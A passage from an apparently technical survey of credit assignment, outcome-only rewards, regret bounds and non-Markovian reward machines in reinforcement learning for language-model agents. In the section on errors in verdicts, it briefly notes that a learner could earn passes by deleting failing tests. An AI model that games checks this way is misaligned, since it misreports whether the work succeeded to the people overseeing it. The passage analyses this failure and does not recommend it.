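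Two design choices help the network assign rewards to the right steps. A state often contains a record of earlier events, such as the score in a game, so a network could predict the return from the last screen and give the earlier actions no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore feed it the changes between consecutive steps. They also use an LSTM, a network whose memory can stay unchanged until something important happens. Its prediction then tends to stay constant through unimportant steps, which receive no reward. An ordinary network makes a new prediction from every state, and each small error would become a false reward.

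The team tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks, each designed to expose a weakness in a rival method. In one, the learner's opening moves either earned 50 points at once or lost 50 points and earned 150 at the end, with 18 random moves in between. RUDDER reached 90% of the best possible average return in fewer episodes than every rival on all three tasks, and its lead generally grew with the delay.

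The results on 52 Atari games were more modest. Adding RUDDER to PPO made learning faster on 32 games and gave higher final scores on 29, barely more than half. It helped much more on four games that the team selected for their long delays:

| Game | Frames between action and reward | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bowling* | 200 | 56 | 192 |
| *Solaris* | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| *Venture* | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
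| *Seaquest* | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

These averages come from three training runs per game. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM performs poorly on extremely long sequences, and in the Atari tests they redistributed rewards only within stretches of 500 frames. The method needs some episodes to earn more than others. If every attempt fails, the network learns to predict zero and there is no reward to redistribute.

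### Why every token gets the same credit

Language-model training mostly went back to the simplest approach. GRPO applies each attempt's single score to every token the model wrote. If an attempt to fix a bug succeeds, training makes its useless commands more likely along with the useful ones. The effects on useless commands should cancel out over many attempts, but more decisions share each score when attempts are longer.

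The main reason for accepting this is that GRPO needs no critic. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *GraphHCA* that a critic for a large language model takes substantial resources to train and can be unstable when the only reward comes at the end. It may also fail to rank actions correctly, which is the one job that would justify training it. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) stopped episodes partway through, sampled several possible next actions, and ran each one to the end several times to estimate its value. They then checked whether a PPO critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order. The critic's rankings got worse with distance from the end, and were close to random in the third of cases farthest from it. A critic can thus predict returns fairly well overall without being able to tell which of two actions is better.

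Their remedy resembles RUDDER. The critic also learns to predict the attempt's probability of success, and each action gets credit according to how much that probability changes afterwards. The method gives this credit less weight when the predictions have matched outcomes poorly. It raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the other methods tested, though not in every setting.

### Finer credit without a critic

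Other methods from 2026 assign credit to individual steps by comparing attempts at the same task. If an agent reaches the same situation in several attempts and then takes different actions, the later results are evidence about those actions. This comparison is more specific than one score per attempt, but it often uses only a few examples.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the two. Its method, GACA, calculates an episode-level advantage A(E), as in GRPO, and a step-level advantage A(S) that compares steps where the model saw the same observation. The credit for a step is

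A = (1 − w)·A(E) + w·A(S), with w = min(0.5 + 0.25·c, 1)

where c measures how surprising the model's response was, based on the probabilities it gave its own tokens, relative to the average for that attempt. An average response has c = 1 and w = 0.75. The reasoning is that a surprising response often marks a point where the model could have acted quite differently, so the choice is more likely to matter.

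On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GACA reached 96.9% success, compared with the same borrowed figure of 72.8% for GRPO. The paper's controls suggest that finer credit accounts for less than half of this 24-point gap, because the same training with only episode-level credit reached 85.9%. Step-level credit alone reached 84.6%. The best fixed mixture of the two reached 93.1%, while shuffling the weights among the steps of each attempt gave 88.5%. Both mixing the two kinds of credit and choosing how to weight each step seem to help, although the main result comes from a single training run.

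GraphHCA, the method of Zhu and colleagues, starts from successful outcomes and looks back. Suppose a household robot in the kitchen opens the fridge 30% of the time, but did so in 60% of the attempts that later succeeded. The ratio of these two figures, 2, measures how strongly the action is associated with success. Estimating the 60% figure for every possible action would normally take another model or another pass through the same one. Zhu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that, if each action has only one possible result, the ratio is also

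P(success | next state) / P(success | current state)

In the example, opening the fridge must have doubled the chance of success, say from 20% to 40%. The credit is the logarithm of the ratio, about 0.69, and an action that halved the chance would get −0.69. To estimate the probabilities, GraphHCA merges all attempts at a task into one graph, treating identical states as a single point. It sets the value of success to 1 and failure to 0, then works backwards through the graph, with a small discount so that detours reduce an action's credit. A useful step can earn credit even in a failed attempt if other attempts succeeded from the state it reached.

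On ALFWorld, GraphHCA improved success by up to 24.6 percentage points over GRPO and up to 4.7 points over the best other method that assigned credit by step. ALFWorld suits GraphHCA because its objects and rooms come in a limited number of arrangements, so the same states recur. In software tasks, two attempts rarely leave the files in exactly the same state. When no other attempt passes through a state, GraphHCA gives no step-level credit there and uses only GRPO's single score.

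*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own citations to estimate which steps mattered. During a long search for an answer, the model periodically replaces its history with a summary and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. Training then multiplies the credit for cited turns by a weight based on similar turns in other attempts at the same question. A turn cited only in successful attempts gets extra credit, one cited repeatedly in failed attempts and never in successful ones can get a larger penalty, and one cited in both gets no boost. Without this comparison, a model could make its citations useless for training by citing every turn.

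On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that take many searches to answer, Self-Credit beat the strongest rival by 8.5 percentage points with an eight-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so the gains were about seven and five questions. Self-Credit also gained 4.9 and 4.7 points on two other research benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the results were due to chance. But RUDDER's guarantee doesn't cover Self-Credit, because it changes how much weight some turns receive in training instead of moving a fixed amount of reward between them.

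### Late rewards and long tasks

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on language-model agents and concluded that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer. The noise calculation supports this. But models have improved quickly at long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that late rewards cannot teach such tasks at all.

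METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this improvement with the *time horizon*. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model should complete half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In METR's original data, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are still getting better quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and finds that some abilities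 are still improving exponentially.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

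Even a precise time horizon wouldn't show that outcome rewards alone can teach such tasks, because these models start from pretraining and often from worked examples. Developers also rarely disclose how they divide rewards among steps. Time horizons don't measure how many attempts training took, and the hours a task takes a person don't translate directly into the number of actions between a decision and its reward.

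The ALFWorld run with only episode-level credit is more direct evidence. Its tasks lasted up to 50 steps, and the model reached 85.9% success with one score per attempt. That model, too, had already learned to follow instructions beforehand. A capable model can therefore learn to complete tasks of moderate length from a late reward, though finer credit improves the result.

Better credit assignment cannot make up for the lack of a dependable result. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

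## One verdict per episode: what the theory says it costs

Even if the verdict at the end of each episode is dependable, a learner that sees only one score per episode needs more episodes than one that sees a score at every step. Depending on the assumptions, the increase ranges from a factor about equal to the number of steps to an exponential factor.

### How much information a verdict carries

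Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability p, its verdict carries on average

−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits

| Success rate | Average information per verdict |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

At a 1% success rate, a pass carries 6.6 bits of information because passes are rare. But 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries only 0.014 bits. At a 99% success rate, each of the rare failures carries 6.6 bits and each pass only 0.014.

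In the earlier task, with four actions at each of 20 steps, only one sequence is correct. Identifying it takes 40 bits, so 40 episodes would be enough if every verdict carried a full bit. But the verdict on a random attempt carries only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits. Dividing 40 by that gives about a trillion episodes, which is roughly how many random search takes. The one-bit maximum therefore matters much less here than the success rate.

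The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, a model predicts each token and then sees the right one. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a token still supplies about 3 bits late in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on a long software task, before it gets a single verdict. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than pretraining.

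Ord adds that these figures are ceilings, and that a model may not absorb all the information it gets. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a program works is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast similarly defends reinforcement learning on the grounds that pretraining text may explain how to do a task but doesn't contain the reasoning a model could use to correct its own mistakes. The same essay argues that low success rates make the shortage worse than Ord's token counts suggest.

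The limit applies to training on verdicts, not to everything people call reinforcement learning. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay points out that the Go program AlphaGo learned to imitate the move probabilities from its own search, which supplied hundreds of bits per game.

Ord guesses that reinforcement learning improved reasoning models so quickly because it teaches narrow skills in depth, though it gives less breadth than pretraining does. The essay doesn't test this hypothesis. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more computing at the time of use typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. By this estimate, reinforcement learning scales poorly, but that doesn't show that a shortage of information is the cause.

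Counting bits also leaves out what the learner observes during the episode. A software agent reads error messages and test output, which reveal a lot about the program. In the theorems below, the learner can use such observations to work out how its environment behaves, so it needs the verdict only to learn what is worth doing.

### Regret and sample complexity

Theorists measure how efficiently an algorithm learns in two ways. The first, *regret*, is the best policy's average return minus the average return of the policy the learner used in each episode, summed over K episodes. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to K. If regret grows only as √K, the average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so four times as many episodes halve it.

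*Sample complexity* is the number of episodes needed to find a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A regret of c·√K corresponds to roughly c²/ε² episodes, so ten times the regret means a hundred times the episodes. Below, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The formulas omit constants and logarithms, so they show how regret and sample complexity grow, but not how many episodes a given task takes.

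### Solving for the hidden rewards

In the setting of Efroni and colleagues, the learner knows the states it visited and the actions it took, but sees only the total reward for each episode. It can work out the individual rewards by combining totals from several episodes. Suppose one drive contains three smooth turns and one hard stop and scores 2.6, while another contains one smooth turn and three hard stops and scores 1.4. The only rewards that fit both scores are 0.8 for a smooth turn and 0.2 for a hard stop. With noisy scores and more unknowns, the learner uses least squares to find the rewards whose sums best match the totals.

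If the learner already knows how actions change the state, one of their algorithms has a regret of S·A·H·√K. With a reward at every step, the best possible regret is H·√(SAK), even when the learner has to discover how actions change the state. In a task with 8 states and 4 actions, seeing only totals multiplies the bound by about 6. The algorithm must also solve a generally intractable optimisation problem. A practical version for a learner that doesn't know the environment has a regret of S²·A^1.5·H^1.5·√K, which is about 290 times the best possible regret with step rewards if the same task has ten steps.

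These guarantees are for particular algorithms, so they may overstate how much the feedback itself slows learning. In *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Lancewicki and Mansour (2025) found the best possible regret in a harder setting, where an adversary may change the rewards from one episode to the next. When the learner knows how the environment responds and SA is at least H², that regret is H²·√(SAK) if the learner sees only each episode's total reward and H·√(SAK) if it sees the reward at each step. The extra factor of H means the learner needs H² times as many episodes to reach the same average shortfall.

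For a 100-step task, that is 10,000 times as many, compared with 100 times in the earlier noise calculation, which assumed that the noise was independent across steps. An adversary can make all the rewards in an episode rise or fall together, which makes the total much noisier.

For each action in each state, their algorithm estimates the average total reward of the episodes in which the learner took that action, without solving for the hidden rewards. Those totals include rewards from earlier steps, but the action can't affect them. On average, they add the same amount to the estimate for every action available in that state, so the comparison between actions is still fair.

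Later work extends these results to other settings. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) obtains regret that grows as √K in environments described by a limited number of features, even when the number of states is huge. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms whose regret grows as √K when an adversary chooses the rewards but only as log K when rewards follow fixed probabilities, provided the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions.

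Simple policy-gradient training also needs only an episode's total reward, but Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of episodes it requires can grow exponentially with H when exploration is difficult. The guarantees above depend on algorithms that explore deliberately.

### Learning from pass or fail

Chatterji and colleagues replace the total with a pass/fail verdict. They assume that the chance of passing is an S-shaped function of a hidden score, which is a weighted sum of d features of the trajectory, such as the number of hard stops. The learner is given the features but not the weights, so the algorithm estimates the weights from past verdicts and adds a bonus where its estimates are still uncertain. It then follows the policy with the highest estimated value, bonuses included.

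Its regret over N episodes grows as √N, the same rate as with step rewards. The number multiplying √N is larger:

H·√((H + S)·S·A) + H² + √(κd)·(d³ + B^1.5)

Here B limits the size of the weights, and κ (kappa) is one divided by the slope of the S-shaped curve at the flattest point the assumptions allow. κ is 4 if every trajectory has a 50% chance of passing, and at least 140 if some have only a 0.7% chance. On the flat part of the curve, even a large improvement in the score hardly changes the verdicts, just as verdicts carry little information when nearly every attempt fails.

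With step rewards, the multiplier is √(HSA), or about 18 for a task with 8 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. If the designer uses one feature for every combination of state, action and step, d is 320 and the last term above exceeds a billion. A designer who can describe the task with a few features gets a much smaller bound. The theorem is good evidence that learning from verdicts is possible, but it gives little information about how long learning takes in practice.

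Choosing the best policy in each round can also be computationally hard, partly because that policy may need to remember the whole episode. Under two further assumptions, Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose regret grows as N^(2/3). Halving its average regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times as many when regret grows as √N.

### Filling in rewards on old data

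The learners discussed so far choose what to try. An *offline* reinforcement learner has only a fixed set of past attempts, and its success depends on how well they cover the behaviour being evaluated. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often a new policy takes an action in a state to how often that action appears in that state in the data.

Suppose the data come from a policy that chooses at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. The new policy takes that action twice as often as the random policy does, so C = 2, but its exact sequence of actions appears only about once in a million past attempts. The conventional view was that learning from totals required such whole sequences to be common in the data, whereas learning from step rewards required only the individual actions to be common.

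Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that covering the individual actions is enough for totals too. They assume that the score is a sum of step rewards, that it lies between 0 and 1, and that the true reward function is among the candidates the learner considers. The learner fits step rewards to the totals by least squares, writes the fitted rewards into the data, and runs any algorithm designed for step rewards. With n attempts and M candidate reward functions, the fitted rewards predict a policy's average return with an error of at most about

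H^1.5 · √(C·log(M)/n)

Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes about H³·C·log(M)/ε² attempts, so doubling the task length H multiplies this bound by eight. If the learner had to cover whole sequences, doubling the length could square the number of attempts. Methods that use step rewards also need a number of attempts proportional to C/ε², so the attempts needed under the two kinds of feedback differ by at most a power of H.

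The result is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel out. If the fit sets the reward for one step 0.3 too high and for another 0.3 too low, the total is still right for any episode that contains both, but a new policy might take the first step without the second. The proof shows that the Markov property largely rules this out.

Suppose a roundabout has two entrances and two exits, and the data include every combination. If the fit overestimates the north entrance by 0.3, it must underestimate both exits by 0.3 to get the totals right for drives from the north. Drives from the south use the same exits, so the fit must overestimate the south entrance by 0.3 as well. Every possible drive uses one entrance and one exit, so the errors cancel under the new policy too.

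This argument works only if different histories can lead to the same state. When a language model writes text, the state is usually everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering states and actions then amounts to covering whole sequences, and the advantage disappears. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a matching limit for algorithms that can only sample complete responses from a model and score them. If good responses are up to C times as common under the target distribution as under the model, such an algorithm must score a number of responses proportional to C. In the hard case, an algorithm that samples fewer than C/40 responses will probably never find a successful one.

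Jia and colleagues also study learners that can restart from the middle of an attempt and run it to the end to estimate how good each step was. They prove that rewarding each action with its advantage under any fixed policy leaves the best policy unchanged, but rewarding it with the probability of success after that action can change which policy is best.

Suppose a model can patch around a bug, which works 60% of the time, or rewrite the faulty function, which always works if done carefully and otherwise fails. The current policy is careful in only 10% of rewrites. If each of the two decisions along the way is rewarded with the chance of success under the current policy, the patch totals 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the careful rewrite totals 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so the learner prefers the patch.

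Now suppose the current policy picks each approach half the time, so it succeeds 35% of the time. The patch's advantages are 0.25 and 0, which sum to 0.25. The careful rewrite's are −0.25 and 0.9, which sum to 0.65, so the rewrite now ranks higher. This ranking is correct because each sum is the approach's final chance of success minus the same 0.35.

### A two-step task that takes exponentially many episodes

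Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, return to learners that gather their own data. They redefine C as a property of the environment that measures how well the best possible data set could cover every policy the learner might use. Their algorithm needs about C·H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the functions it considers. This is within a factor of about H of the number a comparable method needs with step rewards.

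The algorithm fits rewards and values together, because fitting rewards first can leave the learner stuck on the worse action. In one example, the first step always gives a reward of 0.20, and the second gives 0.20 for action 1 or 0.19 for action 2. A learner that has only tried action 2 has only observed totals of 0.39. Those totals also fit a wrong model in which the first step gives nothing and the second gives 0.38 for action 1 or 0.39 for action 2. Under that model action 2 is better, so the learner never tries action 1 and never gets the data that would correct the model.

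Chen and colleagues also construct a task with only two steps in which totals are exponentially worse than step rewards. The target is a hidden direction in d-dimensional space, chosen from a list of candidates that all point in clearly different directions. There is room for a huge number of candidates: more than 600 million when d is 100. The learner's first action is to pick a candidate, which then becomes the state for the second step. Let x be the cosine of the angle between the guess and the target, so that x = 1 for a correct guess and is at most 2/3 for any other. The average rewards are

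step 1: [1 + x + max(0, x − 2/3)] / 3

step 2: (1 − x) / 3

| Closeness of the guess (x) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

A better guess raises the reward for step 1 and lowers the reward for step 2 by the same amount. With outcome feedback, the learner sees only a pass or a fail, and the chance of passing is the sum of the two rewards. Every wrong guess passes 67% of the time, however close it is, so the learner has to test the candidates one by one, and the number of episodes grows exponentially with d, the number of coordinates in the target. With step feedback, the learner also sees the second reward, which falls linearly as the guess improves. Each episode then gives information about the target's coordinates, and about d²/ε² episodes are enough.

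This is consistent with the bound of C·H³/ε². Each guess leads to its own state, so no data set can cover all of them well. C is therefore at least as large as the number of candidates, which makes the upper bound exponential in d too. Coverage measures how many situations a learner has to visit, regardless of how the rewards are related. Step feedback does better here because the straight-line pattern lets the learner draw conclusions about states it has never visited, and adding the two rewards cancels that pattern. Exact cancellation is contrived, but partial cancellation is easy to imagine. For example, driving faster may improve the speed score but worsen the comfort score.

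### When every step has to be right

Ren and Xie (2026) proved in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that offline learning from totals takes about H⁴·C/ε² attempts when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The corresponding lower limit with step rewards is H³/ε², so learning from totals increases the number of attempts by a factor of H. The hardest case in their proof is a fixed chain of states with two actions at each step. Nothing about this environment is uncertain, so the difficulty comes entirely from adding up the rewards. Learning from which of two attempts a person prefers has the same dependence on H, though the constants can be large.

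Learning can be much harder when the score is not a sum. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which an attempt succeeds only if every step does, and prove that an offline learner may need about 2^H attempts even with C no larger than 2. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions, one right and one wrong. A single attempt marked step by step would reveal the right action at every step. Random attempts include each right action about half the time but all 20 only about once in a million, and with only a final verdict, the failures reveal almost nothing.

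A bug fix resembles this task if one wrong edit ruins it. Most real tasks are easier, because an agent can undo an edit and more than one fix will pass. Ren and Xie also identify scoring rules other than sums that avoid the need for exponentially many episodes. The rule must preserve enough information about the individual steps, and the learner must know it in advance.

### Errors in the verdict

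The theorems leave out several practical matters. Most of them assume that the true reward function is in the set of functions the learner chooses from. Chen and colleagues' general algorithm also requires an optimisation that they call computationally inefficient. The bounds are for the hardest task that fits the assumptions, whereas a pretrained model has already learned a lot about the tasks people actually give it.

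The theory's most important omission is the possibility that a verdict is wrong. The non-adversarial results for totals assume that every trajectory's score is correct on average, while the adversarial results treat whatever losses the learner receives as the true ones. Chatterji and colleagues define the goal as the number of passes, so their model cannot represent a pass that the designers would reject.

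Random errors do limited damage. If a checker reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, a policy with a true success rate p appears to succeed at a rate of 0.1 + 0.8p. Better policies still score higher, but the differences between them shrink by a fifth, so near a 50% success rate the learner needs about 1.6 times as many episodes to detect them.

More episodes don't correct systematic errors in the verdicts. If a test suite passes every patch that deletes the failing tests, deleting tests is an optimal policy under those verdicts. An algorithm with low regret will find that policy or one that scores equally well, and it can't learn to tell a working repair from a deleted test because both pass.

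## Rewards that depend on the whole history

Even a correct verdict can depend on events that the learner has no record of. An inspector may accept a gearbox only if the robot tightened the screws in the right order, but the screws are all tight at the end either way. A passenger may be happy with a ride if the car jolted them at most once, but the car's position and speed on arrival don't show how many times it jolted them. Both verdicts are non-Markovian, because the current state, the action and the next state don't determine them.

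End-of-task judgements often depend on the whole history because people care about how a robot does a job as well as the result. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should close each door it opens and enter restricted areas only after getting permission.

### A passenger who tolerates one jolt

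Suppose a pothole early in a trip jolts the passenger half the time, whatever the car does. The car later reaches a junction where it can take a smooth road or a shortcut. The smooth road causes no jolts, but gets the car there on time in only 70% of trips. The shortcut always gets the car there on time, but its speed bump jolts the passenger once. The passenger approves of the trip if the car is on time and has jolted them at most once.

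| Policy at the junction | Approval after no jolt | Approval after one jolt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the smooth road | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always take the shortcut | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Take the shortcut only if there has been no jolt | 100% | 70% | 85% |

If the state contains only the car's position and speed, a policy without memory has to treat both cases alike. The best it can do is 70%, and choosing between the roads at random gives between 50% and 70%. With a Markovian reward, some policy without memory always does at least as well as every policy with memory, so no Markovian reward on this state can rank the 85% policy above every policy without memory.

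According to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), a learner that assumes rewards are Markovian will behave sub-optimally in such cases. Here it would average over trips with and without the pothole jolt, find that the smooth road does better overall, and always take it.

Chatterji and colleagues note that the best policy may need memory even when a trajectory's features are sums over its steps. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, the policy would need to remember the running score or, since the learner doesn't know the weights, a running total of each feature.

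### Adding memory to the state

The standard fix is to add the relevant history to the state. For the passenger, a counter with the values 0, 1 and "more than 1" is enough.

A *reward machine* is a systematic way to keep such records. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite automaton, which moves between a fixed set of internal states when certain events happen. The machine has a starting state, final states, a rule for choosing the next state and a rule for the reward. A separate *labelling function* detects the events.

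Suppose a robot arm has to hold a part up to a camera, press it against a gauge to check its size, and then push it into a socket. The two checks leave no mark on the part, so the arm's position doesn't show whether it has done them. A reward machine for this job needs three working states and two final ones, "done" and "failed":

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
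| Unchecked (start) | camera sees the part | photographed | 0 |
| Unchecked | part enters the socket | failed | 0 |
| Photographed | part fits the gauge | measured | 0 |
| Photographed | part enters the socket | failed | 0 |
| Measured | part enters the socket | done | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine in its current state and earns nothing, so using the gauge before the camera doesn't count. The learner now observes both the arm's position and the machine's state. When the arm holds the part just above the socket, the learner should move it to the camera if the part is unchecked, move it to the gauge if the part has only been photographed, and push down if the part has been photographed and then measured. The reward is Markovian over these pairs of position and state, so standard algorithms apply.

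If the arm has 1,000 distinguishable positions, the enlarged problem has 3,000 states in which the learner must choose an action. Storing every position the arm has visited would take far more memory, since ten steps allow up to 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, histories. The machine is small because it stores only the part of the history that affects the reward.

The learner doesn't have to practise separately in each machine state. After every movement, the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues calculates what reward and next machine state the same movement would have produced from each of the three working states, and trains on all three results. A robot that puts an unchecked part into the socket fails, but its experience still helps it learn how to reach the socket. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same separation to learn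 how the environment behaves. With s for the arm's position, u for the machine's state and a for the action, it splits the transition probabilities into two parts:

P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(u′ | u, s′)

The learner can then estimate how the arm moves once instead of three times.

Training a separate policy to finish each stage as fast as possible is riskier. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot that has to bring coffee to an office learns to go to the nearest coffee machine, even though using another would make the whole trip shorter.

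A reward machine doesn't make the reward less sparse. The assembly robot still earns nothing until it has completed all three stages. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) replaces true-or-false judgments with scores for how well a trajectory satisfies each rule, so the learner gets feedback throughout the episode.

### From temporal logic to reward machines

Designing the extra memory by hand is harder than these examples suggest. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) observed that keeping it compact generally takes considerable cleverness. They proposed writing the reward in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "someone asked for coffee earlier, and the robot has coffee now". Their algorithm identifies the history that must be stored and constructs an equivalent problem with Markovian rewards.

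Brafman and colleagues used a more expressive logic and translated each rule into its own automaton. The enlarged state consists of the original state plus the current state of every automaton, so a designer can add a rule without rebuilding the existing automata. If each automaton is as small as possible, so is the combination. These methods started from a known model of the environment. Toro Icarte and colleagues brought automata into reinforcement learning, where the learner has to discover how the environment behaves. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* presents algorithms that also learn the automaton from experience.

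The added memory can grow exponentially with the number of facts to remember. A machine for 20 checks in a fixed order needs 20 working states. If the robot may do the checks in any order, the machine has to record which ones are done, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Combining separate rules can also multiply their state counts, so ten rules with three states each can require 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, states. In the worst case, translating a single formula produces an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, although Brafman and colleagues say that automata are usually quite small in practice.

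The memory needed to judge an episode also grows quickly when nobody knows which facts matter. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that must reach a charger without touching lava and must dry off first if it has stepped in water. Two yes-or-no facts are enough to judge the drying rule: whether the robot is wet, and whether it has ever recharged while wet. A system that must infer the rule from demonstrations doesn't know in advance which facts to track, and the number of possible complete histories grows exponentially with episode length.

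A reward machine is a finite automaton, so it cannot count without limit. For example, it cannot check that a robot replaced as many screws as it removed if the number of screws has no upper limit. If an episode has at most H steps, a counter that goes up to H is enough, and the difficulty is then the number of states the machine needs.

### Can a Markovian reward express every goal?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In one sense this is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a designer who wants one particular action in each state can give +1 for that action and −1 for any other, though a designer who already knows the right action in every state has little need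 for reinforcement learning.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a more demanding case, in which the designer accepts several policies and wants the reward to rank all of them above the rest. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions is acceptable. If the state is just the robot's position, no Markovian reward captures this task.

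A smaller task of theirs, with two states and two actions, shows why. Suppose a robot tightens two bolts and should use a different tool on each to spread the wear. Let r₁(A) be the reward for using tool A on the first bolt, r₂(B) the reward for using tool B on the second, and so on. Then

[r₁(A) + r₂(B)] + [r₁(B) + r₂(A)] = [r₁(A) + r₂(A)] + [r₁(B) + r₂(B)]

The left side adds up the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side those of the two unacceptable ones. The sums are equal, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. A designer could reward A followed by B, but this would penalise the equally good B followed by A.

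Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Failures therefore also occur outside specially constructed examples, though a random set of policies may not resemble a task anyone would want done.

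Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. They prove that when a designer has several objectives, a Markovian reward can express only a weighted sum of them. Suppose the designer wants to maximise the lower of two scores, speed and comfort. One driving policy averages 4 for speed and 0 for comfort, and another averages 0 and 4. Tossing a coin between them before each trip averages 2 for both, so it is the best of the three for the designer. But with weights w₁ and w₂, the two policies earn 4w₁ and 4w₂, and the coin toss earns their average, 2w₁ + 2w₂, so no choice of weights ranks it above both.

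Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Someone might prefer a guaranteed score of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total score. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markovian reward can't reproduce the effect of such a function across all possible trajectories if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Any new reward that ranks every trajectory in the same order as the original can only rescale the return and add a constant.

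### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a Markovian reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. Four of their five conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
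- **Transitivity:** a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never changes which is preferable.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

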